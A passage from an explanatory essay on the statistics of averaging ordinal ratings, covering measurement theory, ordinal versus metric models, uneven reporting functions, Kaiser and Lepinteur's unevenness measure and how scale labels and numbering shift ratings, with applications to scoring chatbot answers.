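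A total can be smoother than a single answer because different questions have different thresholds. A student who likes the course slightly more than another may give a higher answer on only one question out of eight. But the evidence from simulations is weaker than it looks, because it shows that the test rarely finds a difference between equal averages, not that the averages put latent attitudes in the right order. Williams adds that summing ordinal answers may make the totals look more like a bell curve, but provides no way to tell whether two differences in the underlying attitude are equal.

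This defence gives little support to averaging single ratings from 1 to 10. Carifio and Perla say that researchers should only very rarely analyse one item alone. Asking a judge the same question ten times reduces noise, but a judge that gives a 7 to answers of widely varying quality will do so each time. Averaging over 80 prompts doesn't turn one item into 80 either, because the judge still rates each answer on a single question. A rubric with eight separate questions about each answer would be closer to what Carifio and Perla defend, but it would bring back the problem of averaging over criteria.

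### Whether quality is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell raises the more basic objection that psychologists assume the attributes they study are quantities and assign numbers to them without testing that assumption. Michell defends the classical theory of measurement, which Williams summarises. On this theory, measuring something means estimating how many units of it there are, so a height of 185 centimetres is 185 times one centimetre. Only some attributes have a structure that makes this possible, and whether a particular attribute has it is a question of fact.

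The interval-scale assumption isn't obviously true of ratings of chatbot answers. An answer may go from a 3 to a 4 because it no longer contains a false claim, and from an 8 to a 9 because it has a better example. Williams makes a similar point about IQ, where one person may score higher than another by knowing more facts or by having a better technique for remembering digits. If improvements differ in kind rather than in amount, it makes no sense to ask whether the steps are equal, and a more detailed rating scale wouldn't change that.

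Researchers can, at least in principle, test whether an attribute such as quality is a quantity. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory showing that, under certain conditions, judgments of order alone can establish equal steps. If accuracy and clarity each add to quality, for example, one condition is that a rater who prefers the clearer of two accurate answers also prefers the clearer of two equally inaccurate ones. A rater might well prefer the muddled falsehood, because a clear one misleads more people. That would be evidence against adding accuracy and clarity together, though meeting the condition wouldn't prove that the steps are equal.

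### False alarms, misses and reversals

In practice, how often averaging leads to wrong conclusions matters more than whether it is permissible. For *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert. Every article that analysed ordinal data used a *metric* model, which treats the numbers as measured amounts. They show that treating ordinal data this way can produce false alarms (finding a difference where there is none), misses (failing to find a real difference) and reversals (finding a difference in the wrong direction).

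A made-up case shows how all three can happen. Suppose latent quality does come in equal units, and a judge rounds it to the nearest whole number from 1 to 10, so that anything above 9.5 gets a 10 however good it is. The quality of each model's answers follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model's average rating over many answers is then

$$1+\sum_{k=1}^{9}\Phi\left(\frac{\mu-k-0.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

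where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Model D is consistent, with an average quality of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, and its average rating is 8.93. Model E is erratic, with a standard deviation of 3. The table gives E's average rating for three different values of its average quality.

| E's average quality | E's average rating | Better model by average rating | Better model by average quality | Error |
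|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.25 | D | Neither | False alarm |
| 9.5 | 8.54 | D | E | Reversal |
| 10.25 | 8.93 | Neither | E | Miss |

The errors come from the scale's upper limit. The judge gives E a 10 for an answer worth 13, but a 5 for an answer worth 5, so E loses credit for its best answers and gets the full penalty for nearly all its bad ones. Williams notes that this measurement error is systematic and depends on the quality being measured. Liddell and Kruschke show that averaging over several questions doesn't remove it.

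The thresholds in this example are equally spaced, so equal steps don't guarantee a correct comparison. But if D and E had the same spread, the one with the higher average quality would always have the higher average rating. Different spreads distort the comparison most when ratings bunch near the top, as Gemini's did.

Liddell and Kruschke say that nobody can reliably detect these errors while treating the ratings as metric. They recommend ordinal models, which estimate latent averages from how often each rating occurs. The model they favour assumes that latent quality follows a bell curve, so Bond and Lang's objection that another shape could reverse the order of the averages applies to it. The model can also give wrong results when quality has a real maximum, as it does for answers to arithmetic problems.

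### How many differences human evaluations miss

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, examined how studies where people rate machine-written text can miss real differences between systems. They fitted an ordinal model to six sets of real ratings, for qualities such as fluency and informativeness, to estimate how much raters and texts vary. They then simulated studies comparing two systems that differed by design, and measured the *power* of each method of analysis, which is the share of studies in which it finds the difference.

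The simulated studies had 50, 100 or 500 items per system and 3 or 10 raters per item. Each rater saw 25 items. The difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between neighbouring thresholds to the whole distance. Howcroft and Rieser ran 100 simulations for each combination and analysed every simulation with both an ordinal model and a linear model that treated the ratings as interval data.

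The ordinal model was always more likely to find the difference, and with 50 items it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest when the ratings varied a lot and the systems differed slightly, and it nearly disappeared when the ratings varied little. In the real data, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. Unless variation was low, a researcher needed the ordinal model to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size with 100 items and three ratings each. An earlier survey had found that the typical study used 100 items and four raters, so Howcroft and Rieser conclude that most human evaluations are too small to detect typical differences.

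They generated the simulated ratings from an ordinal model, which gave that kind of model an advantage. They also measured only misses, which are easier to fix than reversals. Collecting more ratings can often make up for the linear model's lower power, and a language-model judge can supply thousands cheaply. For models D and E, more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

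### Calculating, predicting and measuring

The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they are defending different claims about the mean. Lord's statistician was right about one of these claims, that anyone can average ratings, or the numbers on football uniforms, and test whether the result is due to chance.

A stronger claim is that the mean predicts something useful. Even Stevens, in a passage that Velleman and Wilkinson quote, allowed a "kind of pragmatic sanction" for means of ordinal data because they often lead to "fruitful results". MeasuringU, a company that studies how people use websites, describes a study in which 62 people rated how easy two car-rental sites were to use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Budget averaged 4.05 and Enterprise 2.98. Budget's ratings dominate Enterprise's, so every order-preserving recoding would still give Budget the higher mean, and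 a company choosing which design to copy could safely rely on the means. MeasuringU recommends averaging ratings for decisions like this, but warns against saying that Budget is one unit easier to use, or 36% more usable.

The strongest claim is that the mean measures average quality. This requires that quality be a quantity, that the steps between ratings be equal, and that no important differences be lost at the ends of the scale. Successful predictions don't show that these conditions hold. Average ratings might correctly predict which of two chatbots people will keep using. But if one chatbot's ratings stochastically dominate the other's, averaging the squared ratings will give the same prediction, and the ratings and their squares can't both have equal steps.

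## How people turn a judgement into a number

A rater reads an answer, forms a view of how good it is, and turns that view into a number, such as 7. Economists call the rule that connects the latent quality to the number a *reporting function*. The ratings have equal steps, and so form an interval scale, if and only if this function is a straight line.

A recoding maps the number back to the quality. For equal steps in the recoded number to represent equal steps in quality, the recoding has to stretch the scale where the reporting function is nearly flat, because one point there covers a wide range of quality, and shrink it where the function is steep, because one point there covers little.

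### Four possible shapes

Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 100 and that the rater can give any rating from 1 to 10, including fractions. The table shows how much an answer's rating rises when its quality rises by 10 from different starting levels.

| Reporting function | Quality rises from 0 to 10 | From 45 to 55 | From 90 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Flattens near the top | 1.71 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
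| S-shaped | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| Single jump at 50 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

(With $q$ as quality divided by 100, the first three functions are $1+9q$, $1+9(2q-q^2)$ and $1+9(3q^2-2q^3)$.)

If the function flattens near the top, turning very good answers into excellent ones barely raises the average rating. The average also favours models with consistent quality. A model whose answers all have a quality of 70 gets an average rating of 9.19, but a model with the same average quality gets 8.38 if half its answers are at 40 and half are at 100.

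With an S-shaped function, an erratic model gets a lower average rating than a consistent model of equal average quality when both are strong, but a higher one when both are weak. For example, a model that always produces answers of quality 30 averages 2.94, while one that alternates between 0 and 60 averages 3.92.

If a rater gives a 10 to every answer that passes some threshold and a 1 to every other answer, the average depends only on the share that pass. A model with 80% of its answers above the threshold averages 8.2, whether they pass narrowly or easily. Few raters are this crude, but a rater who gives nearly every sound answer an 8 and nearly every flawed one a 3 comes close.

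### Category ratings and magnitude estimates

Psychologists first studied the shape of the reporting function with sounds, lights and weights. *Ratio Scales and Category Scales for a Dozen Perceptual Continua* (Stevens and Galanter, 1957) compared two ways of putting numbers on a sensation. In category rating, people sort tones into a fixed set of numbered classes from softest to loudest. In magnitude estimation, they can use any numbers, as long as a tone that seems twice as loud gets a number twice as large.

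When Stevens and Galanter plotted category ratings against magnitude estimates, the curve flattened near the top for loudness, brightness and heaviness, but was nearly straight for pitch and position. They thought the curve flattened because people notice small differences more easily among faint sounds than among loud ones, and so use up more of their categories at the faint end. Stevens trusted the magnitude estimates and regarded the category ratings as distorted.

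But the disagreement shows only that at least one of the methods distorts people's judgements, and it might be the one in which they choose numbers freely. Norman Anderson thought it was, and looked for a test that didn't rely on magnitude estimates. In a typical experiment, people rated how much they would like someone described by a few adjectives. Suppose that each adjective adds a fixed amount to the impression, and that the reporting function is linear. Then changing "cold" to "warm" should raise the rating by the same number of points for a clever person as for a dull one. On a graph with one line for "warm" and one for "cold", the lines should be parallel. Anderson found roughly parallel lines in many such experiments and concluded that carefully collected ratings have equal steps.

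The test checks two assumptions at once. If $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two adjectives, the lines are parallel when the impression is $a+b$ and the reporting function is straight. They are also parallel when the impression is $a\times b$ and the reporting function is logarithmic, because $\log(ab)=\log a+\log b$. Anderson could fairly reply that this coincidence is unlikely to recur across many kinds of judgement, but that wouldn't prove the reporting function is straight. The test would also be hard to use on chatbot answers. If a rater prefers clear answers when they are true but muddled ones when they are false, the lines will cross even if the rater's steps are equal.

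As Plant (2024) explains in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, the Weber–Fechner law concerns how a physical stimulus relates to an experience, while the reporting function concerns how that experience relates to a number. Under the law, a light or sound has to roughly double in physical strength for the sensation to grow by one unit. This doesn't show that ratings of feelings must be nonlinear, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they are. Researchers who inferred the law from people's reports had to assume that the reports were linear, so they can't then use the law to show that reports aren't.

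### Height, quitting and changes from week to week

People's ratings of their own height can be compared with their measured height. Plant reports that Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function from Objective Reality to Subjective Feelings*, asked people to mark how tall they were for their gender on a line from "very short" to "very tall". The marks correlated with measured height at 0.8, and the relationship was effectively a straight line.

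This is good evidence that people can use a bounded scale evenly, but weaker evidence that they do so for everything they rate. Most people know their height in centimetres or inches, which already have equal steps, and may convert it to a rating. They can't do the same for the quality of an essay, because nobody knows it in such units. Most people are also of roughly average height, so there are few observations at the ends of the scale, where uneven steps matter most for ratings that cluster near 10.

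Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, compared ratings with behaviour rather than with a physical measurement. They found that people's satisfaction with things like their job or housing predicts whether they later leave, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. A fall from 8 to 7 therefore goes with about the same rise in the chance of leaving as a fall from 4 to 3.

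Because the chance of quitting follows a straight line with job satisfaction ratings, the average rating is useful to an employer who wants to know how many people will leave. To conclude that the ratings mark equal steps in satisfaction, one must also assume that each extra unit of dissatisfaction adds the same amount to the chance of quitting. If people instead put up with a job until it becomes unbearable, the chance of quitting rises slowly at first and then steeply as dissatisfaction grows. The straight line between ratings and quitting would then mean that equal steps in rating represent unequal steps in satisfaction.

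Plant also draws on a study by Krueger and Schkade (2007), who asked people about their feelings twice, a week apart. The answers changed by about the same amount whether people had started high or low. If a point near the top of the scale stood for much more happiness than a point near the bottom, the same real change in mood would look much smaller among happy people. Inferring that the points are similar in size requires assuming that happy people's moods really vary as much as unhappy people's, and Plant appeals to intuition to support that assumption.

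### Why a cooperative person might use equal steps

Plant also argues that we should expect anyone who is trying to be understood to use equal steps. The argument combines the philosopher Paul Grice's view of conversation as a cooperative activity with the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without talking.

1. People who answer a survey want to convey accurately how they feel.
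2. A number conveys this only if they use the scale as other people do, and they can't ask the others.
3. In such situations people choose whatever seems most obvious to everyone. Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station.
4. Equal steps are the obvious choice, because people already use them for height, weight and length. Nobody could guess which of the countless possible curves another person had in mind.
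5. The obvious endpoints are the realistic limits, so that 10 means about as happy as anyone can expect to be.
6. A cooperative respondent therefore uses equal steps between realistic limits.

Where people set the endpoints of a scale affects the size of the steps between its numbers. Someone who gives a 10 to every good day has no higher number for a better one, so their 10 covers a wide range of happiness. People can avoid this problem by setting the endpoints at realistic limits, even if happiness has no maximum. Plant compares such a scale to a kettle thermometer that stops at 100 degrees, which is high enough for anyone boiling water.

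The premise that raters want to be understood fits a wellbeing survey better than it fits a guest who gives a hotel a 1 to punish it, or a paid rater who wants to finish quickly. The premise that equal steps are the obvious choice is more doubtful, because people can share an uneven scale without having to guess a formula. If schools treat every mark below 50% as a fail, their pupils may learn that 1 to 4 all mean "bad", and those who rate chatbot answers the same way will be understood by others who share the habit. Plant says that people absorb norms about scales intuitively rather than reasoning them out. If so, whether their steps are equal depends on which norms they have absorbed, and the argument can't establish that.

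Ng (2008) proposed an S-shaped reporting function for happiness. Happiness has no logical maximum, so a scale that covered every possible level in equal steps would be useless for ordinary life. On such a scale, losing a job might change someone's score by only 0.000002. Ng's function keeps most of the scale for common levels and squeezes the extremes into the ends. Plant replies that setting the ends of the scale at realistic limits solves the problem more simply, and that nobody could work out which S-shaped curve someone else was using.

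Realistic limits are easier to agree on for happiness than for AI outputs. Plant thinks people in every society see similar extremes of joy and misery because they share the same biology. But the best answer a rater can expect from a chatbot improves every year. A rater who keeps adjusting the scale to the current best will expect a much better answer for a 10 in 2026 than in 2023.

Plant calls this reasoning speculation and accepts that people may not behave as it suggests. Plant also argues that uncertainty alone is no reason to give up equal steps, because anyone who rejects them has to say which way the scale bends. If bends in opposite directions seem equally likely, equal steps remain the best guess. That is a good reason to leave the numbers as they are when nothing better is available. But a modest bend in one direction could reverse a half-point lead, so one needs to know how large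 the bends are before trusting it.

### Measuring how uneven the steps are

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) used four methods to investigate how people turn a judgement into a number. Their sample was 1,268 people chosen to resemble the adult population of the United Kingdom.

- **Linear prompting.** Half the people rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 as usual. The other half also read an instruction to treat the scale as linear, so that the difference between 4 and 5 was as large as that between 6 and 7. Everyone then said where they were within their chosen point. Kaiser and Lepinteur matched the two groups by rank. If 30% of the first group answered 6 or lower, for example, they looked for the value that 30% of the second group fell below. If people already use equal steps, the matched values should be evenly spaced.
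- **Height.** People rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and later gave their actual height. The average height at each point shows how large the steps are.
- **Weight.** This worked in the same way as height.
- **Sliders.** People who had not seen the instruction moved a set of markers along a line to show how far apart the points had seemed when they rated their life satisfaction. They first had to reproduce an uneven scale to show that they understood the task, and 82% managed it.

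To compare the results, Kaiser and Lepinteur use a measure called $C$, which is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when one step takes up the whole scale. Let $g$ be the list of steps between neighbouring points, $K$ the number of points, and $l_1$ and $l_K$ the values of the lowest and highest. Then

$$C=\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{maxVar}(g)}\right)^{1/\alpha},\qquad \mathrm{maxVar}(g)=\frac{K-2}{(K-1)^2}\,(l_K-l_1)^2$$

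The numerator is the variance of the steps, and the denominator is the largest variance they could have. Kaiser and Lepinteur set $\alpha$ to 2, which makes $C$ a ratio of standard deviations. A scale with a $C$ of 0.1 is then as uneven as a weighted average of two scales, with 10% of the weight on a scale that has a single jump and 90% on one with equal steps.

| Method | Estimate of C | 95% confidence interval | Where the steps were widest |
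|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prompting | 0.105 | 0.078 to 0.153 | Slightly wider from 0 to 4 |
| Height | 0.111 | 0.102 to 0.178 | From 8 to 10 |
| Weight | 0.151 | 0.115 to 0.229 | Much like height, but more marked |
| Sliders | 0.105 | 0.095 to 0.115 | Different for different people |

The methods give roughly similar estimates of how uneven the steps are but different estimates of where the unevenness lies. The reporting function appears flatter near the bottom when estimated from linear prompting and flatter near the top when estimated from height. With the sliders, 42% of people reported equal steps, which supports Plant's argument for a large minority and counts against it for the rest. Of the ready-made shapes, 11% of people chose a concave one, 9% a convex one and 9% some other shape, while 30% made their own.

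Kaiser and Lepinteur argue that $C$ is unlikely to exceed 0.3, because four different methods would all have to be biased towards equal steps. But such a shared bias is more plausible than it sounds. If people can't follow an instruction to use equal steps, the two groups in the prompting experiment will look alike however uneven their scales are. People know their height and weight in evenly spaced units, which could make their ratings of them unusually even. And the sliders were set to equal steps by default, so anyone who left them alone appeared to use equal steps, although Kaiser and Lepinteur did ask those people to confirm that they meant it.

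Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) dealt with the slider problem in a revised version of the paper. In a new survey of 549 people in the United Kingdom and 578 in the United States, the sliders started at random positions, and everyone had to spend at least a minute on the task. The average $C$ rose to 0.174, and about 36% of people said they had wanted equal steps. Random starting positions can push $C$ upward, because sliders left untouched give a $C$ of about 0.3, so Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated how far people had failed to move the sliders and corrected for it. Depending on the corrections and on whom they excluded, the average lay between 0.149 and 0.198. Other methods gave estimates from 0.119 to 0.235. Correa Mackliff (2025), for example, asked people directly how large each gap seemed and got 0.124.

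Kaiser and Lepinteur say that all these results rule out perfectly equal steps, because none of the confidence intervals includes 0. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because $C$ can't be negative. A careless movement of a slider, or a few unusually tall people at one point on the scale, will usually push the estimate up even if the true steps are equal.

The average of many people's $C$ values can also exaggerate the problem for a large panel. If one person's steps are too wide at the top and another's are too wide at the bottom, both have a high $C$, but their combined scale may be nearly even. A developer who relies on a single rater doesn't benefit from this cancelling. In the 2026 survey, about a third of people reported equal steps, and roughly another third had a $C$ above 0 but below 0.2. That leaves about three in ten above 0.2, only a few of whom exceeded 0.5.

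### How little it takes to reverse a close comparison

An estimate of 0.1 or 0.15 may sound negligible, but the recoding that put model A ahead of model B was in this range. It turned the nine steps between 1 and 10 into 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their variance is $1/9$ and the largest possible variance is 8, so

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{1/9}{8}}\approx 0.12$$

Even that is more than a reversal needs. Kaiser and Lepinteur derive a formula for the least uneven scale that brings an estimated difference down to zero. Applied to two average ratings, it is

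$$C_{\min}=\frac{|\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B|}{(l_K-l_1)\sqrt{(K-2)\,V}}$$

$V$ is the variance of the nine differences between the two models' shares of ratings at or above each point from 2 to 10. The formula holds as long as no step has to shrink to zero. A large gap between the averages makes a reversal harder, while a large $V$ makes it easier because each model is then well ahead on some part of the scale.

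For models A and B, the gap is 0.5 and $V$ is about 0.136, so $C_{\min}$ is about 0.053, which is half the lowest estimate from either survey. At that value the two averages are equal, with the two steps between 5 and 7 worth 1.23 points each, the three between 7 and 10 worth 0.82 each, and the rest worth 1.02 each. If the steps are any more uneven in the same way, A has the higher average.

Whether uneven steps put A ahead of B also depends on where the wide steps lie, which $C$ doesn't measure. A rater with a $C$ of 0.12 whose widest steps are between 8 and 10 would put B even further ahead. The experiments show that bends of an ordinary size are enough to leave open which is better, but their results differ on the shape, so they don't show that A is better. Anyone publishing a half-point lead could use this formula and the counts of each rating to check whether their own result is open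 to the same doubt.

### How much published research depends on equal steps

Kaiser and Lepinteur ran this kind of check on 1,610 analyses, which they reproduced from 73 papers on wellbeing published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. The analyses contain 28,522 coefficients. Each coefficient is the estimated difference in wellbeing ratings that goes with, for example, being unemployed, after adjusting for things like age and income. For each one, they looked for the least uneven scale that would change its sign, so that something that seemed to lower wellbeing would seem to raise it.

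About 60% of the signs can change if any order-preserving recoding is allowed. If $C$ has to stay below 0.15, the 2025 paper's limit for a plausible scale, 18% can change, which Kaiser and Lepinteur round to 20%. The 2026 version gives 0.15 to 0.20 as the plausible range and 25% as the share of signs that can change.

These percentages include many coefficients that nobody drew conclusions from. About 81% belong to background variables whose results the papers never printed, and many are so close to zero that a small change could reverse their sign. Kaiser and Lepinteur say that plausible recodings reverse virtually none of the results that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. However, nine significant results in their own list of the field's main findings change sign at a $C$ below 0.20. One is the positive link between education and life satisfaction in Layard and colleagues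 (2014), which reverses at a $C$ of only 0.049.

Statistical significance is more fragile. About 85% of the main results with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 lose their significance under some recoding in the plausible range, but 95% of results with a p-value below 0.001 stay below 0.05 under every order-preserving recoding. Results from natural experiments, such as a reform that affected some regions and not others, were also harder to reverse than others of similar statistical strength.

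The sizes of effects are less stable than their signs. Kaiser and Lepinteur use 1.2 million American survey responses to calculate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. No order-preserving recoding of these data can make unemployment look good or income look bad. If the steps on the scale are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year. If $C$ can be as high as 0.20, the amount could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Across nine papers that estimated both effects, plausible recodings could put the average ratio of the unemployment effect to the income effect anywhere from about 2 to 5 in size.

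### What this answers in Bond and Lang's argument

None of this contradicts Bond and Lang's mathematical result that stretching the scale in suitable ways can reverse almost any comparison of average happiness. Kaiser and Vendrik had already replied that most of those stretches are too extreme to take seriously. Plant quotes their conclusion that reversals are "impossible or implausible for almost all variables of interest", and adds that Bond and Lang give no evidence that people's scales bend so strongly. Kaiser and Lepinteur contribute a way to measure how extreme a stretch is and some data on how far people's scales actually bend. Their experiments found nothing close to a $C$ of 0.6, so anyone who needs a value that high to reverse a finding now has to explain the discrepancy.

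The reply works less well against Bond and Lang's other point, that people who give the same answer may differ in ways it hides. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this by comparing whole-number ratings with the finer ratings people gave when asked where they stood within their chosen point. The two produced nearly identical coefficients. In three further datasets, where people gave the two ratings at different times, only 2 of 42 coefficients looked troublesome, so rounding to whole numbers does little harm. But the finer scale also stops at 10, so it can't reveal whether some people at the top are far happier than others.

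There is also no independent measure of happiness to check the sliders against. They record what people believe about their own scales. Someone who thinks the step from 8 to 9 felt as large as the step from 3 to 4 may be right, or may just find even spacing natural. Bond and Lang hold that happiness has no natural unit. If they are right, there may be no fact about the size of the steps for people to report. Kaiser and Lepinteur themselves claim to have found only a range of recodings that deserve to be taken seriously, not the one true reporting function.

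Applying that range to ratings of AI outputs requires a further assumption, because the surveys were about life satisfaction, height and weight. People have direct access to their own feelings and have known their height for years. A rater scoring an unfamiliar answer on tax law has neither advantage and may use the scale less evenly, or may use it more evenly if the instructions say clearly what each point means. Kaiser and Lepinteur also examined economics papers that used similar scales for trust, attitudes to risk and political preferences. They found that order-preserving recodings could reverse between 44% and 58% of the signs, compared with about 41% for wellbeing papers in the same journals. Those figures measure how much the results depend on the spacing between points, but don't show how people actually spaced them.

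A developer could easily try linear prompting on AI outputs by showing the same answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters, telling only one group to treat every step on the scale as equal, and comparing the ratings. If the instruction changed the ratings, that would show that the raters' usual steps were uneven, and roughly where. If it didn't, the steps might already be equal, or the raters might be unable to follow the instruction.

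## How labels, number ranges and earlier items change ratings

The reporting function, the rule a rater uses to turn quality into a number, depends partly on how the question is asked. A person may give the same answer a lower rating because the form labels the numbers differently, or because the other answers in the batch are better.

### How far apart the words are

Many forms put a word beside each number, such as "poor" beside 2 and "good" beside 4. If a rater chooses by the words and thinks "good" is much nearer to "excellent" than to "fair", the steps between the numbers won't be equal for that rater. Researchers measure these distances by asking people to give each word a number or a length on a line, without saying what the word describes.

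In *Ordinal and Cardinal Utility*, the economist van Praag (1989) had 364 people give each of five labels a number from 1 to 1,000 and a line up to 40 units long. The table shows the average positions on a scale from 0 to 1, next to the positions that equally spaced labels would have.

| Label | From numbers | From lines | With equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Bad | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
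| Not bad, not good | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Good | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Very good | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

In the answers given as numbers, the step from "bad" to the middle label is 2.4 times the step from "very bad" to "bad". Van Praag still concluded that people space the labels equally, since nearly all the averages lay within one standard deviation of their equal-step positions. Plant also reads the results as roughly equal steps. But the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, and an average of 364 people is much more certain than one person's answer. The average number for "bad" is about 15 standard errors below its equal-step position. Van Praag suspected that people place the early labels low to save room for the better ones.

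The positions from numbers score about 0.17 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure $C$, which is 0 when all steps are equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated similar values for numbered scales, so these labels don't seem to have made people's steps much more or less even. The calculation assumes that people space the numbers from 1 to 1,000 evenly. In *The Relativity of the Welfare Concept*, van Praag admits he cannot establish whether a fall from "very good" to "good" equals a fall from "good" to "amply sufficient". These are the usual names for marks of 9, 8 and 7 in Dutch schools.

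People who see five labels in order may spread them out for neatness. In a survey by the polling company YouGov, Britons scored a much longer list of descriptions from 0 to 10. The averages in *How good is “good”?* (Smith, 2018) include 1.76 for "very bad", 2.60 for "bad", 3.38 for "below average", 5.09 for "average", 6.92 for "good" and 8.95 for "excellent". As in van Praag's results, "very bad" and "bad" are close together.

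By these figures, changing one word can make the steps of a scale much more even. A scale of "very bad", "bad", "average", "good" and "excellent" has steps of 0.84, 2.49, 1.83 and 2.03 and a $C$ of about 0.19. Replacing "bad" with "below average" changes the steps to 1.62, 1.71, 1.83 and 2.03, and $C$ falls to about 0.05. People also agree about some words more than others. "Average" and "not bad" both score about 5.1, but 66% of people gave "average" exactly 5, while only 33% gave "not bad" that score.

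Labels can also refer to something countable. In *Subjective Assessments of Legibility in Ancient Manuscript Images* (2021), people rated images of old manuscripts on a five-point scale from "0-20% readable" to "80-100% readable". The steps are equal in the share of text that is readable, but not necessarily in usefulness, because the last illegible line may contain the date a historian needs. A form for rating chatbot answers could similarly ask what share of the claims are true, but the steps might still be unequal in overall quality.

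### The mean opinion score

Engineers who test audio and video often ask people to rate each clip as bad, poor, fair, good or excellent. They code these labels as 1 to 5 and call the average the *mean opinion score*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2003) recommends these labels for audio but warns that the labels between bad and excellent may introduce bias.

YouGov's British figures suggest that the step from "good" to "excellent" is wider than the average step below it. "Excellent" is 2.03 points above "good", while the three steps from "bad" through "poor" and "fair" to "good" total 4.32 points, an average of 1.44 each. An average that counts every step equally would therefore give too little credit to a system that turns good clips into excellent ones.

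Studies disagree about how unevenly quality labels are spaced. *Graphic Scaling of Qualitative Terms* (1986) reports regular intervals between the terms, with only slight differences between five areas of the United States and the city of Rome, but concludes that such scales are ordinal. Zielinski, Brooks and Rumsey found the ITU's labels particularly uneven. But in their three listening tests, people used the scales almost linearly, perhaps because they ignored the labels.

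On a graphic scale, the labels sit at equal distances along a line, so a listener can easily ignore the words and go by position alone. Uneven labels probably do more harm when a rater picks a word and a researcher adds the number later. Even on a continuous scale, though, labels can attract ratings. The University of Surrey's *Reports on Progress* describes listeners who were free to use any value but gave the labelled values most often, with smaller clusters halfway between them. *Semantic label bias in subjective video quality evaluation* (Mitrea, Bensaied and Le Callet, 2019) proposes a formula for removing the labels' influence from the mean opinion score, supported by experiments with 440 people.

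Translating labels can also change ratings. In one test plan, VQEG, a group that studies video quality, has the labels translated for each country but accepts that this causes a slight bias. Ratings of the same word can differ even between countries that share a language. In identical YouGov surveys, "abysmal" averaged 2.55 among Americans and 1.21 among Britons, while "perfect" averaged 8.75 and 9.16. Americans may mean something milder by these words, or may be less willing to use numbers near the ends of the scale.

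Differences between countries' ratings are hard to attribute to the labels alone. In *ODAQ*, Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 26 expert listeners at laboratories in Germany and the United States rate recordings from 0 to 100. The American averages were about 6 to 12 points higher for recordings that had lost their high frequencies. Torcoli and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have understood the labels differently. But the groups agreed almost perfectly about recordings with gaps in the sound spectrum, which would be surprising if the only difference was that one group found the labels milder.

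### From 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5

The numbers on a rating scale can change how people interpret its verbal labels. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a 1988 experiment in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw an eleven-point ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but some versions ran from 0 to 10 and others from −5 to +5. On the 0 to 10 version, 34% chose a point from 0 to 5, while 13% chose one of the equivalent points, −5 to 0, on the other version. After both were converted to a 0 to 10 scale, the average was 6.4 for the first version and 7.3 for the second.

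Schwarz and colleagues think that people read 0 as a lack of success and −5 as outright failure. The difference also appeared when students rated their parents' success, and in a small experiment where 22 students interpreted someone else's ratings, which suggests that it wasn't just caused by embarrassment at giving oneself a negative number. The 22 students guessed that a person had failed about twice as many exams when the rating was −3 on the −5 to +5 scale as when it was the equivalent 2 on the 0 to 10 scale.

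In one study, people's answers moved towards the positive end when seven points were numbered from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) cites this study and tests such changes on language models. The effect can also go the other way. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analysed answers from 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain about the effects of climate change. When asked about its effects on people around the world, 82% chose a point below the middle on the −5 to +5 scale, compared with 71% on the 0 to 10 scale.

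Both results make sense if raters take the negative half of a scale to mean "actively bad". Few people think of their lives as failures, but many expect climate change to do harm. If so, negative numbers might lower ratings of harmful chatbot answers and raise ratings of merely dull ones, in which case no fixed correction would make the two formats comparable.

Starting a scale at 1 instead of 0 can change how people answer. Pew Research Center's *On a scale from 1 to 10* describes an experiment in which people in three countries placed their politics on a scale from 0 to 6 or from 1 to 7. In France and Germany the most common answer was 3 on both scales, although 3 is the centre of the 0 to 6 scale and left of centre on the 1 to 7 scale. Pew suggests that people halve the top number to find the middle. Anyone who does this on a 1 to 10 scale will treat 5 as the midpoint, leaving four steps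 below it and five above. If the two halves cover equal ranges of quality, each step below 5 has to be 25% wider than each step above it.

### How many points and how many labels

Schwarz and colleagues report that earlier research favoured scales of about seven points and usually recommended five to nine. Seven-point scales did best on reliability and on people's ability to tell the points apart, and they left the fewest people undecided. Labelling every point also gave more reliable answers than labelling only the ends. But reliability is only a measure of consistency, and people can use unequal steps consistently. Full labelling gets harder as scales get longer, and MeasuringU considers it impractical for eleven points.

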